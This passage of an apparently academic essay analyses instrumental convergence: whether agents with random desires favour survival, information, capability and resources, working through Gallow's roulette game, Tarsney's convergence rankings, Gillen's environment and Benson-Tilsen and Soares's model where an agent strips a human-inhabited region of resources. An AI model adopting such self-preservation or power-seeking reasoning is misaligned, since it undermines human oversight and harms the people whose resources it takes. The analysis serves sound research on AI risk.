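An act usually rules out some options that its alternatives leave open. In Take or Wait, an agent that waits can no longer get the first prize, so neither available set contains the other. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes. If the first prize is relabelled as the second, the set available after taking it fits inside the set available after waiting. In such cases, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but not always more likely,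 because the extra options may be too closely related to the others to make a difference.

Tarsney points out that an agent may accept some risk of an outcome it dislikes in order to reach a larger set of later choices. How much risk it will accept depends on its desires and on what the larger set adds.

Gallow also mentions several drawbacks of larger menus. Choosing from a long list takes effort, and someone may reasonably prefer a shorter one that somebody else drew up. Having more options than other people can also provoke resentment and competition. In a grand-world decision, the agent can care about all of these effects, but a random desire function is as likely to place a high value on them as a low one, so they don't cancel the bias. They would reduce the bias if we already knew that the agent disliked deliberation or delay.

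### Russian roulette

In Gallow's second example, the agent may not survive to make its later choices, whereas in Take or Wait it is certain to get them if it waits. At each stage, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it plays and lives, it faces the same choice again.

Gallow says that, other things being equal, an agent with normally sampled desires is much more likely to play at the first stage than to take the safe option. He gives no figures, but one can work out a game with at most two rounds. It has five worlds. Let s be the value of taking the safe option at the start, d₁ the value of dying in the first round, and t the value of living through one round and then stopping. Let d₂ be the value of dying in the second round, and v the value of living through both. All five are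 independent draws from the same normal distribution. The agent has three plans:

- Stop at once, with expected utility s.
- Play once and then stop, with expected utility d₁/6 + 5t/6.
- Play twice, with expected utility d₁/6 + 5d₂/36 + 25v/36.

The variance of each plan's expected utility is σ² times the sum of its squared weights, which gives σ², about 0.722σ² and about 0.529σ² for the three plans. Both plans that begin by playing include the world where the agent dies in the first round, so their expected utilities have a covariance of (1/6)²σ², or about 0.028σ².

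Stopping at once is best if it leads both of the other plans. Its two leads have variances of 1.722 and 1.529 and a covariance of 1.028, so the correlation between them is

ρ = 1.028 / √(1.722 × 1.529) ≈ 0.633.

The chance that both leads are positive is

P = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π) ≈ 0.359.

This formula also gave the odds for three one-off acts. Statisticians usually call it Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Stieltjes with an earlier statement of it. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the safe option at the start 35.9 per cent of the time and plays the other 64.1 per cent.

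A resolute agent with the same desires over the same five worlds has the same odds. The odds change slightly if we also distinguish worlds by the plan the agent was following. Dying in the first round while meaning to stop afterwards is then a different world from dying in that round while meaning to play on, and the agent may value them differently. The two plans that begin by playing no longer share a world, so the covariance of the leads falls to 1, ρ to 0.616, and the chance of stopping at once to 35.6 per cent.

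| Plan | Worlds don't record the plan | Worlds record the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Play once, then stop | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| Play twice | 31.0% | 31.2% |

Gallow remarks that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option at the first stage. The table supports this only if the resolute agent's worlds record its plan and the sophisticated agent's don't. In that case, the difference comes from what the two agents can care about. An agent that cares which plan it was following fails one of the conditions under which resolute and sophisticated choice must agree. Gallow also imagines a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. Such an agent would have a 33.3 per cent chance of stopping at once, but the three plans differ in how much they leave to chance, so desires sampled from a normal distribution don't make them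 equally likely.

The difference grows with the number of rounds. For three rounds, the calculation uses the corresponding formula for three leads, which is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the three arcsines.

| Maximum number of rounds | Safe at first stage, worlds don't record the plan | Safe at first stage, worlds record the plan | Safe at first stage, all plans equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
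| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 30.1% | 29.4% | 25% |

When the worlds don't record the plan, the chance of taking the safe option levels off at roughly 24 per cent as the maximum number of rounds increases. It would fall towards zero if all plans were equally likely, but the agent has only about a 16 per cent chance of living through ten rounds, so plans that differ only after the tenth have almost the same expected utility, and adding more of them gives playing very little further advantage. When the worlds do record the plan, each new plan has its own independent values, and the chance of taking the safe option does fall towards zero, though very slowly. So Gallow is right that the agent is much more likely to play in a long game, but when the worlds don't record the plan, the odds of playing never get much beyond three to one.

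### Later choices and survival

Gallow uses the roulette game to argue that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards self-preservation. An agent that takes the safe option is certain to live but has no further choices to make. Playing makes further choices possible, though not certain, and that possibility is enough to produce the bias.

The agent is willing to play partly because of how the model treats death. A random desire function is as likely to rank death above a given outcome as below it, so the risk of dying doesn't count against playing on average. With five bullets in the six chambers instead of one, a sophisticated agent in the two-round game still chooses to play in the first round about 53 per cent of the time. The small chance of reaching the second choice gives playing a slight advantage.

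The result changes if we know the agent dislikes dying. Suppose both deaths have the same fixed value, below μ, and the other three values are still normal draws. In the two-round game with one bullet, the safe option becomes the more likely first act once death is about 1.85 standard deviations worse than an average outcome. Only about 3 per cent of random draws are that low. Most people would rate their own death at least that low, which may be why the example seems so strange. But if an agent's desires are drawn at random, we can't assume it shares this attitude.

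Death can also count against playing because a dead agent can't choose anything. Tarsney uses this to defend survival as a convergent means. A destroyed agent can no longer affect what happens, so its available set contains a single lottery. If the agent could have brought about the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then by surviving, it keeps that lottery and usually gains many others. By Tarsney's theorem, a random agent is then more likely than not to choose survival. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. For example, an agent might be unable to reproduce the exact consequences of its own destruction.

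The two arguments are compatible because they concern different choices. Tarsney compares death with a life that still contains choices. In Gallow's game, the agent chooses between a life with no further choices and a gamble that may lead to more. Tarsney's theorem doesn't rank those two acts. The safe option's outcome is certain, while every plan that begins by playing has an uncertain outcome, so neither act's available set fits inside the other's, however one relabels the outcomes.

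Suppose we change the game so that the agent doesn't have to play to get a later choice. If it takes the safe option, it then chooses between two prizes. If it plays one round and survives, it chooses between two others. The values of the four prizes and of death are independent normal draws. The agent now takes the safe option about 53 per cent of the time, and more than 60 per cent of the time with ten prizes on each side. An agent that dies loses the chance to choose, and that chance is worth more when there are more prizes.

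Random desires therefore favour survival when death is the main thing that would take choices away, but they can favour a deadly gamble when taking it is what leads to the later choices. Anyone using the more-choices bias to predict self-preservation has to argue that the agent's situation is more like the changed game than like Gallow's original. That is plausible for many everyday risks, since a living agent can usually go on to do many things. It is less clear when the safe course would leave the agent alive but unable to act.

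### When more choices means more left to chance

In the roulette game, the bias towards acts that leave less to chance favours the safe option, which has a certain outcome, while the bias towards acts that open more later choices favours playing. Because of the first bias, stopping at once is the most likely of the three plans in the two-round game. The agent still usually plays because of the second bias, since the other two plans both start with playing and are together more likely than stopping at once.

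Gallow described the same conflict in his replies to Gillen about acts that increase an agent's power. Such acts often give the agent more choices later, so more plans begin with them. But those plans also tend to be less predictable, which makes each one less likely to be best. Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the environment Gillen had proposed.

An agent with random desires doesn't always favour the act that leaves more choices open. Suppose one door leads to a choice between two known prizes, and another leads to a choice among a hundred lotteries. Each lottery has its own million equally likely outcomes, and the utility of each prize and outcome is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ. Good and bad outcomes almost cancel within each lottery, so all hundred have expected utilities very close to μ. The agent takes the first door if either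 prize is worth more than that, which happens about 75 per cent of the time. Counting plans would have put the chance at about 2 per cent.

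## Waiting for information before an irreversible act

The more-choices bias describes what an observer should expect of an agent whose desires the observer doesn't know, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to want more choices. In Take or Wait, the agent waits only if it already prefers a later prize. An agent with fixed and known desires can still have a reason to keep its options open, because it may learn something before it has to choose.

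Suppose there are two equally likely states and three acts.

| Act | Worth in the first state | Worth in the second state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose an agent can take one of three acts, a, b or c, and doesn't know which of two states it is in. If it chooses now, its best act is a, which is worth 6. If it learns the state first, it can take b in the first state and c in the second, and get 10 either way. Waiting is therefore worth up to 4, because it lets the agent match its act to the state, even though it adds no new acts.

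If a were worth 12 in both states, waiting would have no value, because no information could change the agent's choice. Weak evidence can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose a is worth 6 again and the agent sees only a signal, which is right with probability q in either state. When the signal points to the first state, b has an expected utility of 10q. A signal that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 8. One that is right 60 per cent of the time changes the agent's beliefs but does not raise its expected utility, since a is still at least as good as b or c.

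### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning. The value is positive whenever the information might change the agent's choice for the better.

The proof, as Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents it, compares two orders of the same operations. For each act j and each possible result k of an observation, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. Then

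value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

value of observing first = Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

In the first line, the agent adds up each act's value over all the results, then picks one act. In the second, it picks the best act for each result, then adds up the values. The second total can't be smaller, because the agent could always pick the same act for every result. In the example, g is 3 for act a in each state, 5 for b in the first state, 5 for c in the second, and 0 otherwise. Adding first gives totals of 6, 5 and 5 for a, b and c, the largest of which is 6, while picking first gives 5 + 5 = 10.

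The gain shrinks as the agent becomes surer of the answer.

| Probability of the first state | Best act now | Its expected utility | Gain from learning the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | a | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | b | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | b | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | b | 10 | 0 |

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey plotted the value of the best act against probability, in a note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). On his assumptions, the curve is convex, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. An observation moves the agent to one of the two points, and the expected value before looking lies on the line, above the value of acting without the observation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version of the argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

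Good's result depends on several assumptions besides the information being free. The observation must not spoil the thing observed. In Skyrms's example, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, so he can't use it when he needs it. The agent must also expect to learn properly and to act well on what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither should expect to gain from looking. The theorem also fails for evidential decision theorists, as Pay for Ignorance showed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

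The learning can take many forms. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the proof to observations that make a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that only thinks, without observing anything. The agent must regard the coming change of mind as learning, which implies that its present probabilities equal the ones it expects, on average, to have afterwards.

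### Information as a convergent means

Good's theorem applies to any desire function, so it suggests that agents with very different ends will gather information. Tarsney argues for this in terms of available sets. A free observation can add lotteries to an agent's available set but never remove any, because the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. In the example, only an agent that looks can follow the rule "b in the first state, c in the second". Tarsney applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from evidence it already has.

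Suppose an agent with random desires must choose among three acts, there are two equally likely states, and the value of each act in each state is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The same act is best in both states a third of the time, and the agent then gains nothing by looking before it chooses. It gains something in the other two-thirds of cases. If it tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it looks about 83 per cent of the time.

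This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it looked. In a grand-world decision it might, and then looking and ignoring the result is no longer equivalent to not looking. Suppose each combination of act and state has one value if the agent looked and another, independent value if it didn't. An agent that looks can pick the best of three values in each of the two states, which gives it μ + 0.85σ on average. An agent that chooses at once gets the best of three averages, or about μ + 0.60σ. Most random agents, about 63 per cent, still gather the information, but the rest choose at once.

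Tarsney concedes that gathering information almost always takes some time or resources, but suggests that the result is still useful as an idealisation. That seems fair when looking takes few resources and the agent is unsure what to do. When looking takes many, whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the gain, and Good's theorem shows only that the gain is not negative.

### When an act can't be undone

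Economists have studied a case in which a government can build a road through a forest now or leave the forest standing for one more period. The road would yield 3 in the first period, which the government forgoes if it waits, and 12 in the second. The forest yields nothing in the first period, and in the second it will be worth either 20 or 0, with equal probability. The government maximises expected value.

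| What the government does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Wait, then decide without having learned anything | 12 |
| Wait, learn what the forest is worth, then decide | ½ × 20 + ½ × 12 = 16 |

A government that ignores the chance to learn will build now, because 15 is more than 12, while one that takes it into account will wait. The difference of 4 between the last two rows is what Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called *quasi-option value* in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example was the development of a wilderness. They assumed a risk-neutral decision-maker, so the extra value doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

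The result depends on the forest being impossible to restore. If the government could remove the road and bring back the forest at no cost, it could build now, collect the 3, and still use what it learns to choose freely in the second period, for a total of 19.

An agent that expects to learn more before its later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called this the *irreversibility effect* and discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average will build too readily. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their subjects' choices strongly supported the predicted effect.

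An agent may do better to act now even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the road yielded 5 in the first period instead of 3, building now would be worth 17, and the government should build because waiting would forgo 5 to gain information worth 4. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that investors should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the original example, waiting forgoes 3 and provides information worth 4, so it has a net advantage of 1. This net advantage corresponds to the option value that financial economists associate with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes that value from the quasi-option value.

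Delay also gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Sometimes the irreversible act is the only way to learn. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. If nobody can discover how an organism behaves in the wild without releasing it, waiting keeps the choice open but provides no information about that behaviour. So an agent that wants information may have a reason to do something it can't undo.

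The effect can fail even when information arrives by itself. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when the agent has a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that the agent is reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, and so may not want to give up much today for a better choice tomorrow. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the agent's position becomes more flexible.

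### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

An agent may also value flexibility because it is unsure what it will want later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans discussed this in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), and Kreps formalized it in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In Kreps's model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. The person has a *preference for flexibility* if they like every menu at least as much as any smaller menu contained in it.

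Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for tomorrow, when they are equally likely to value pizza at 10 and salad at 4, or pizza at 2 and salad at 8. A menu with only pizza is worth 6 on average, and so is a menu with only salad. A menu with both is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. A person sure of tomorrow's taste would value the larger menu no more than a menu with only their preferred dish.

Kreps's theorem reasons in the opposite direction, from choices among menus to uncertainty about tastes. If the choices show a preference for flexibility and meet a further consistency condition, one can represent them by a formula of the form

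V(menu) = Σₛ max u(x, s),

where s ranges over possible future tastes and the maximum is over the items x on the menu. The person chooses as if unsure which taste they will have. The formula has the same structure as the second line in Good's proof, with tastes in place of experimental results.

Kreps's calculation resembles the one behind the more-choices bias, since both involve the maximum of several uncertain values. But Kreps's person is uncertain about their own tastes and so has a reason to want the larger menu, whereas in Gallow's model only the observer is uncertain about the agent's desires.

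### When more options or more news do harm

An agent with a preference for flexibility never prefers to have fewer options, which rules out temptation. Someone who would rather eat salad but will order cake if it is available prefers a menu without cake. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend Kreps's model to agents that sometimes prefer commitment in this way, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. An agent that is certain to keep its desires and act on them does not need to bind itself.

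Deliberation takes effort, which limits how many items on a menu are worth examining. Suppose the items have independent, normally distributed values with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and examining each one reduces the agent's net value by 0.1σ. The best of five items is worth μ + 1.16σ on average, the best of six μ + 1.27σ, and the best of seven μ + 1.35σ. An agent that fixes the number in advance should examine six, because a seventh would add less than 0.1σ. If the menu has a hundred items, the agent can pick six at random and ignore the others. A longer menu therefore leaves the agent worse off only if the agent can't ignore part of it, or if it replaces a shorter list that somebody had already chosen well.

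Having more options can also do harm by changing what other people do, even if nobody resents the extra options. Suppose a garrison values keeping its island at 10, retreating at 4 and fighting at 1. If it can retreat, an enemy that wants the island but not a battle will attack, and the garrison will leave with 4. If it burns its only bridge, the enemy expects a fight and stays away, so the garrison keeps 10. The garrison does better with fewer options because the enemy decides whether to attack by predicting how the garrison will respond. This doesn't contradict the value of larger available sets, since a garrison with a bridge can't obtain the outcome in which the enemy stays away.

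An agent can lose more by waiting than it gains from the information. In the example with acts a, b and c, suppose that waiting multiplies the value of what the agent eventually gets by a fraction d. Waiting is then worth 10d and acting now is worth 6, so the agent should act now if waiting would reduce the value by more than 40 per cent. Gallow's milk-delivering agent is an extreme case, since any delay counts against its only aim.

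Information can still be useful when the agent is in a hurry. Suppose two shops are each ten minutes away in opposite directions, and the agent knows that only one has milk but not which. If it picks a shop at random, it reaches the milk in ten minutes half the time and thirty minutes the other half, an average of twenty. If it first spends a minute phoning to find out which shop has milk, it takes eleven.

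## Acquiring capability before using it

The phone call helps the milk-delivering agent because the agent learns where to go. An agent can also put off its task to get better at it, for example by building a tool, earning money or buying a faster computer. Three of the five means on Bostrom's list are of this kind: cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. They may only make each later choice achieve more, without giving the agent more choices, and the more-choices bias doesn't cover that case.

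### Gillen's million-step environment

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on Gallow's 2023 draft, proposed an environment in which an agent acts 1,000,000 times. A list of 1,000 numbers describes the state of the world at each step, and a random desire function assigns a value to every possible history of these numbers. Standard acts make small edits to the numbers. Other acts correspond to items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Gaining intelligence lets the agent predict the effects of its later acts more precisely, gaining technology makes those effects larger or changes their type, and gaining resources gives the agent more control when it spends them. Gillen thought it was clear that most agents with random desires would take these acts early and use the extra power later.

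Gallow was not at all confident that a random desire function favours acquiring capability before using it, because the bias towards having more choices later favours such acts, while the bias towards leaving less to chance counts against them.

Gillen then changed the environment so that neither bias applied. The agent knows exactly what each act will do, so no plan leaves anything to chance, and it has the same number of acts available whether or not it improves its technology. A small edit adds or subtracts 0.01 at one place in the list. After the act "improve-technology", edits are amplified to 0.1. By Proposition 3, a random desire function is as likely to favour a plan of a million particular small edits as a plan of improving technology and then making 999,999 particular amplified edits. Gillen argued that almost all optimal plans could still begin with the improvement, as most began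 with waiting in Take or Wait.

Whether an agent benefits from acquiring capability first depends on its desires. A million small edits can move a number by at most 10,000, while spending one step on amplification leaves 999,999 larger edits that can move it by 99,999.9. This helps an agent that wants the number to end up far from where it started. Gillen conceded that the result "does depend a little" on the distribution over desires.

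If the values of all the histories are independent draws from the same normal distribution, as they are when Gallow samples desires normally, every history is equally likely to be the best. The agent has 2,001 possible first acts, because it can raise or lower any of 1,000 numbers or improve its technology. If equally many histories follow each first act, the best plan has a 1 in 2,001 chance of starting with the improvement. The improvement therefore fails Gillen's test for a convergent first act, which requires a better than 1/n chance.

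So Gillen's conclusion requires desires that tend to give similar histories similar values. He suggested drawing the desire function from a *Gaussian process*, a standard way of generating random functions that can have this property. But he also said that any other high-entropy distribution would do, meaning one that builds in very little information. Giving every history an independent value seems to fit that description as well as anything could.

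### A walk along a line

A smaller example shows how much the distribution matters. An agent starts at 0 on a line and has three moves. On the first, it can step 1 to the left, step 1 to the right, or stay where it is and upgrade. On each of the other two, it steps left or right by 1, or by 3 if it has upgraded.

Each first act leads to four histories. The agent can end at −3, −1, 1 or 3 without the upgrade, and at −6, 0 or 6 with it.

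| What the agent's desires depend on | Chance that upgrading first is best |
|---|---|
| The whole history, with independent values | 1/3 |
| The end point only, with independent values | 3/7 |
| The end point only, with values that rise or fall steadily along the line | 1 |
| Distance from a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2 | 1/4 |
| Distance from a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 | 3/5 |

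In the first row, four of the twelve histories begin with the upgrade. In the second, three of the seven end points require it. In the third, the agent wants to get as far as possible in one direction, so its favourite end point is −6 or 6. In the last two, the agent wants to finish as near as possible to a target point. If the target is close to home, the upgrade is usually a mistake, because steps of 3 would carry the agent past it.

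The value of capability therefore depends on how desires are structured. Capability helps an agent that cannot yet reach its best outcomes, but in this example it can harm an agent whose best outcomes are nearby. Changing the distribution over desires moves the probability from a quarter to one, although the agent's abilities are the same in every row.

An agent that only wants to go far may delay its task for a long time. If it could upgrade again, tripling its steps each time, it would upgrade twice and take a single step of 9, which is further than upgrading once and taking two steps of 3. In Gillen's environment, if the agent could repeat the improvement and each one multiplied the size of an edit by ten, an agent that wanted to make one number as large as possible would use every step but the last for improvements.

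The upgrade does harm only because it replaces the agent's small steps with large ones. If an upgraded agent could instead choose a length of 0, 1 or 3 for each step, it could reach eleven end points, including the four it could have reached without upgrading. An agent with a nearby target would then lose nothing by upgrading, as long as it cared only about where it finished.

### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

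Tarsney's framework covers cases like this one, in which a stronger position lets the agent do everything a weaker one would. Tarsney starts from a ranking of the positions an agent might reach, and considers a choice between an act that leads to a higher position and one that leads to a lower position. There are three strengths of convergence:

- The ranking is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
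- It is *strictly convergent* if a random agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is *absolutely convergent* if a random agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution over desires that meets Tarsney's conditions. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will keep its desires and go on maximising. If the agent has only two possible first acts, strict convergence means passing Gillen's 1/n test under every such distribution.

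In Proposition 1, Tarsney restates the earlier result about larger available sets as the claim that ranking positions by *inclusion* is strictly convergent. One position ranks above another by inclusion if its available set contains everything in the other's and at least one more lottery. Since the larger set is never worse, Tarsney only has to show that desires favouring an extra lottery have a positive probability.

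For the first part, Tarsney uses the fact that an agent can randomise among its strategies. The agent's available set therefore contains every mixture of the lotteries in it, so a flat boundary can separate any lottery outside the smaller set from all the lotteries inside it. This boundary corresponds to a desire function that gives the outside lottery a higher expected utility than any lottery inside. If its lead is δ, the outside lottery stays ahead when the value of each outcome changes by less than δ/2. So a whole region of desire functions favours the outside lottery, and every such region has a positive probability because Tarsney rules out no desire function in advance.

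An agent that breaks ties by flipping a fair coin chooses the larger set with probability p + (1 − p)/2, where p is the probability that the larger set is strictly better. Suppose the agent on the line chooses between a step to the right and the upgrade that allows steps of 0, 1 or 3. If the eleven end points have independent values from the same distribution, the upgrade is strictly better whenever the agent's favourite end point is one of the eight that a step to the right would rule out. So p is 8/11, and the agent upgrades about 86 per cent of the time.

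Proposition 2 concerns *interiority*, which is more demanding. The smaller available set must lie within the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. This ranking of positions is absolutely convergent. Tarsney proves this by taking the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Because the favourite lottery is in the interior of the larger set, the improved lottery is also in the larger set. The argument works for every desire function except complete indifference, since any other has a worse outcome and a better one.

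The upgrade on the line doesn't meet this standard, because an agent that most wants to finish at 3 can get there with certainty whether or not it upgrades. Interiority requires the stronger position to improve the agent's prospects whatever the agent wants. This is possible only if the agent can't already guarantee its favourite outcome from the weaker position.

### Survival and resources

Survival can meet the stronger standard. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 if the agent is destroyed. If it survives, it can leave those probabilities alone or move 0.01 from any outcome to any other. The lottery that would result from its destruction is then in the interior of its available set, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent chooses to survive.

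Tarsney expects survival to be typically superior in this way, except where the lottery after death lies on the boundary of what the living agent could bring about. This strong conclusion depends heavily on how the outcomes are described. Gallow's agent that wants only to die at once is not an exception to the theorem, because a model of its choice would have to include an outcome that it can reach only by dying. The agent could not reproduce that outcome by staying alive and doing nothing, so the set available after death would no longer lie inside the set available in life.

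Resources such as money, energy and computing power can also satisfy interiority if they raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it tries. Tarsney considers this application more tenuous than survival, because few resources help with every end. For example, steps of 3 did not help the agent with a nearby target until it could also choose shorter steps.

Absolute convergence also doesn't imply a strong preference. In the survival example, staying alive lets the agent shift only 0.01 of probability from its worst outcome to its best. Every agent prefers that to no shift, but few would give up much for it.

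### How much risk capability is worth

Tarsney uses the two rankings to work out when an agent will risk an outcome it dislikes to gain a stronger position. If that position is superior by interiority, any agent that isn't completely indifferent will take the risk when the chance of failure is small enough. If it is superior only by inclusion, some agents will accept a small chance of failure and others won't accept any. No agent would accept such a risk to move from the stronger position to the weaker one.

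How small the chance must be depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent wants one of three outcomes. If it acts now, it gets the outcome it aims for with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.25. If it builds capability first, those probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weaker position's available set is in the interior of the stronger one's, so by Proposition 2 every agent would build first if building were safe. But building may fail, and failure leaves the agent with its worst outcome.

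Let N be the expected utility of acting now, B the expected utility after building successfully, and F the value of failure. The agent should build first if the probability of failure is less than

(B − N) / (B − F).

| Values of the three outcomes | Act now (N) | After building (B) | Highest tolerable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 26.5% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
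| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.725 | 0.89 | 18.5% |

An agent with only one good outcome accepts the most risk, because it gains the most from better aim. As the middle outcome becomes as good as the best, the agent nearly always gets something it likes, so it has less to gain and more to lose, and the risk it tolerates falls towards 16.7 per cent. In this example, every agent builds first if the risk is below 16.7 per cent, and none does if it is above 37.5 per cent.

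Between those limits, the agent's choice depends on its desires. If the three values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, we can calculate what fraction of random agents would build first.

| Risk of failure | Share of random agents that build first |
|---|---|
| 15% | 100% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 26.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 0% |

Building up capability is therefore convergent at a risk of 20 per cent but not at 30 per cent. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is very bad for it. The table gives an answer for one small case, and that answer changes over a narrow range of risks.

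The limits change if failure can be worse than any of the three outcomes. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and failure is worth −9, the agent accepts a risk of failure of at most 2.3 per cent. Delay can have the same effect as risk if the worst outcome is worth 0. With the same three values, the agent should build first only if the delay reduces the value of whatever it eventually gets by less than 26.5 per cent.

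All these figures are for agents that care only about which outcome they get. In a grand-world decision, an agent may also care whether it built up its capability first. Suppose each of the three outcomes has one value if the agent builds first and another if it acts at once, and all six values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Even when building can't fail, only about 66 per cent of random agents then build first, compared with 100 per cent in Proposition 2. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute convergence would fail if agents could have preferences about their own acts. Strict convergence might still hold, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. The 66 per cent figure is consistent with that suggestion, but one example can't establish it.

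### Taking resources from a region one doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that represents resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent assigns some of its resources to each region and picks an act there. The assigned resources determine which acts are possible, and an act can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because having it makes further acts possible. The agent chooses when to stop, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

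The theorems concern a region the agent is indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in such a region a *cheap lunch* if it produces something new and returns everything the agent put in, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

- Theorem 1: if the agent can fit a cheap lunch into an optimal strategy using only spare resources, at least one optimal strategy draws new resources from the region.
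- Theorem 2: if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy draws new resources from the region.
- Theorem 3: Theorem 2 still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Their example, called the Bit Universe, consists of strings of bits. The agent can burn a bit, whether it is a 0 or a 1, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit takes one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a region that starts as 0000, and doesn't care about a second region that starts as 0110. It can get two 1s using only the first region, by burning two bits to flip the other two. If it burns all four bits of the second region, it can flip everything in the first and get four. Theorem 2 implies that every optimal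 strategy takes energy from the second region. Theorem 3 implies that the agent would do so even if it cared about the state of that region, as long as it cared less about that than about two extra 1s. If the first region had started as 1111, the agent would have had no use for the energy, so burning the second region and leaving it alone would both have been optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares let the second region represent the part of the universe where humans live. To critics of Omohundro who had argued that a powerful agent would ignore people because resources are so abundant, they reply that the agent could take the resources elsewhere and the humans' resources too. Anyone who expects the agent to leave the region alone has to argue that stripping it would consume more resources than it yields. Others had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent means. In the model, the agent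 trades only while trade brings it more than it could get by force or in some other way.

These conclusions depend on several features of the model. The agent values only final states, so it loses nothing by taking longer. The model therefore doesn't fit an agent that wants to deliver milk quickly or one that dislikes taking things. The agent's total value is the sum of its values for each region, so it can't care how one region compares with another. It knows what every act will do. It can leave extra resources unassigned, so they never get in its way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that the model treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes it awkward to represent the agent dying or becoming more intelligent. They also note that a real system can't search every strategy for the best one.

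Tarsney objects that theorems with such specific assumptions about goals and environments give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both. The objection seems right, although Tarsney also says this model assumes that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time, whereas the model's agent values only the final state.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't draw desires at random, so their theorems don't show how often desires would meet the conditions. Exact indifference to a region has zero probability if its states have independent values from a smooth distribution, which makes Theorem 3 more useful here than Theorem 2. Suppose an agent can dismantle one region to build a reusable machine that can switch any of several other regions from their present state to one alternative. The values of all the states, including the dismantled one, are independent normal draws and add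 up across regions. A random agent builds the machine 62.5 per cent of the time with one other region and about 98 per cent of the time with ten, because the gains accumulate while the possible loss stays the same. This result again depends on the structure of the desires, since an agent whose values add up across regions can use the machine ten times, and each use is worth something to it regardless of the others.

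### Are these results trivial?

Gallow used the comparison with birthday candles to argue that calling power useful is trivial if power means being able to serve one's ends without giving anything up, because it is then useful by definition. Gallow reads Benson-Tilsen and Soares as instead defining power as having more options, and thinks it less clear that power in that sense is always useful.

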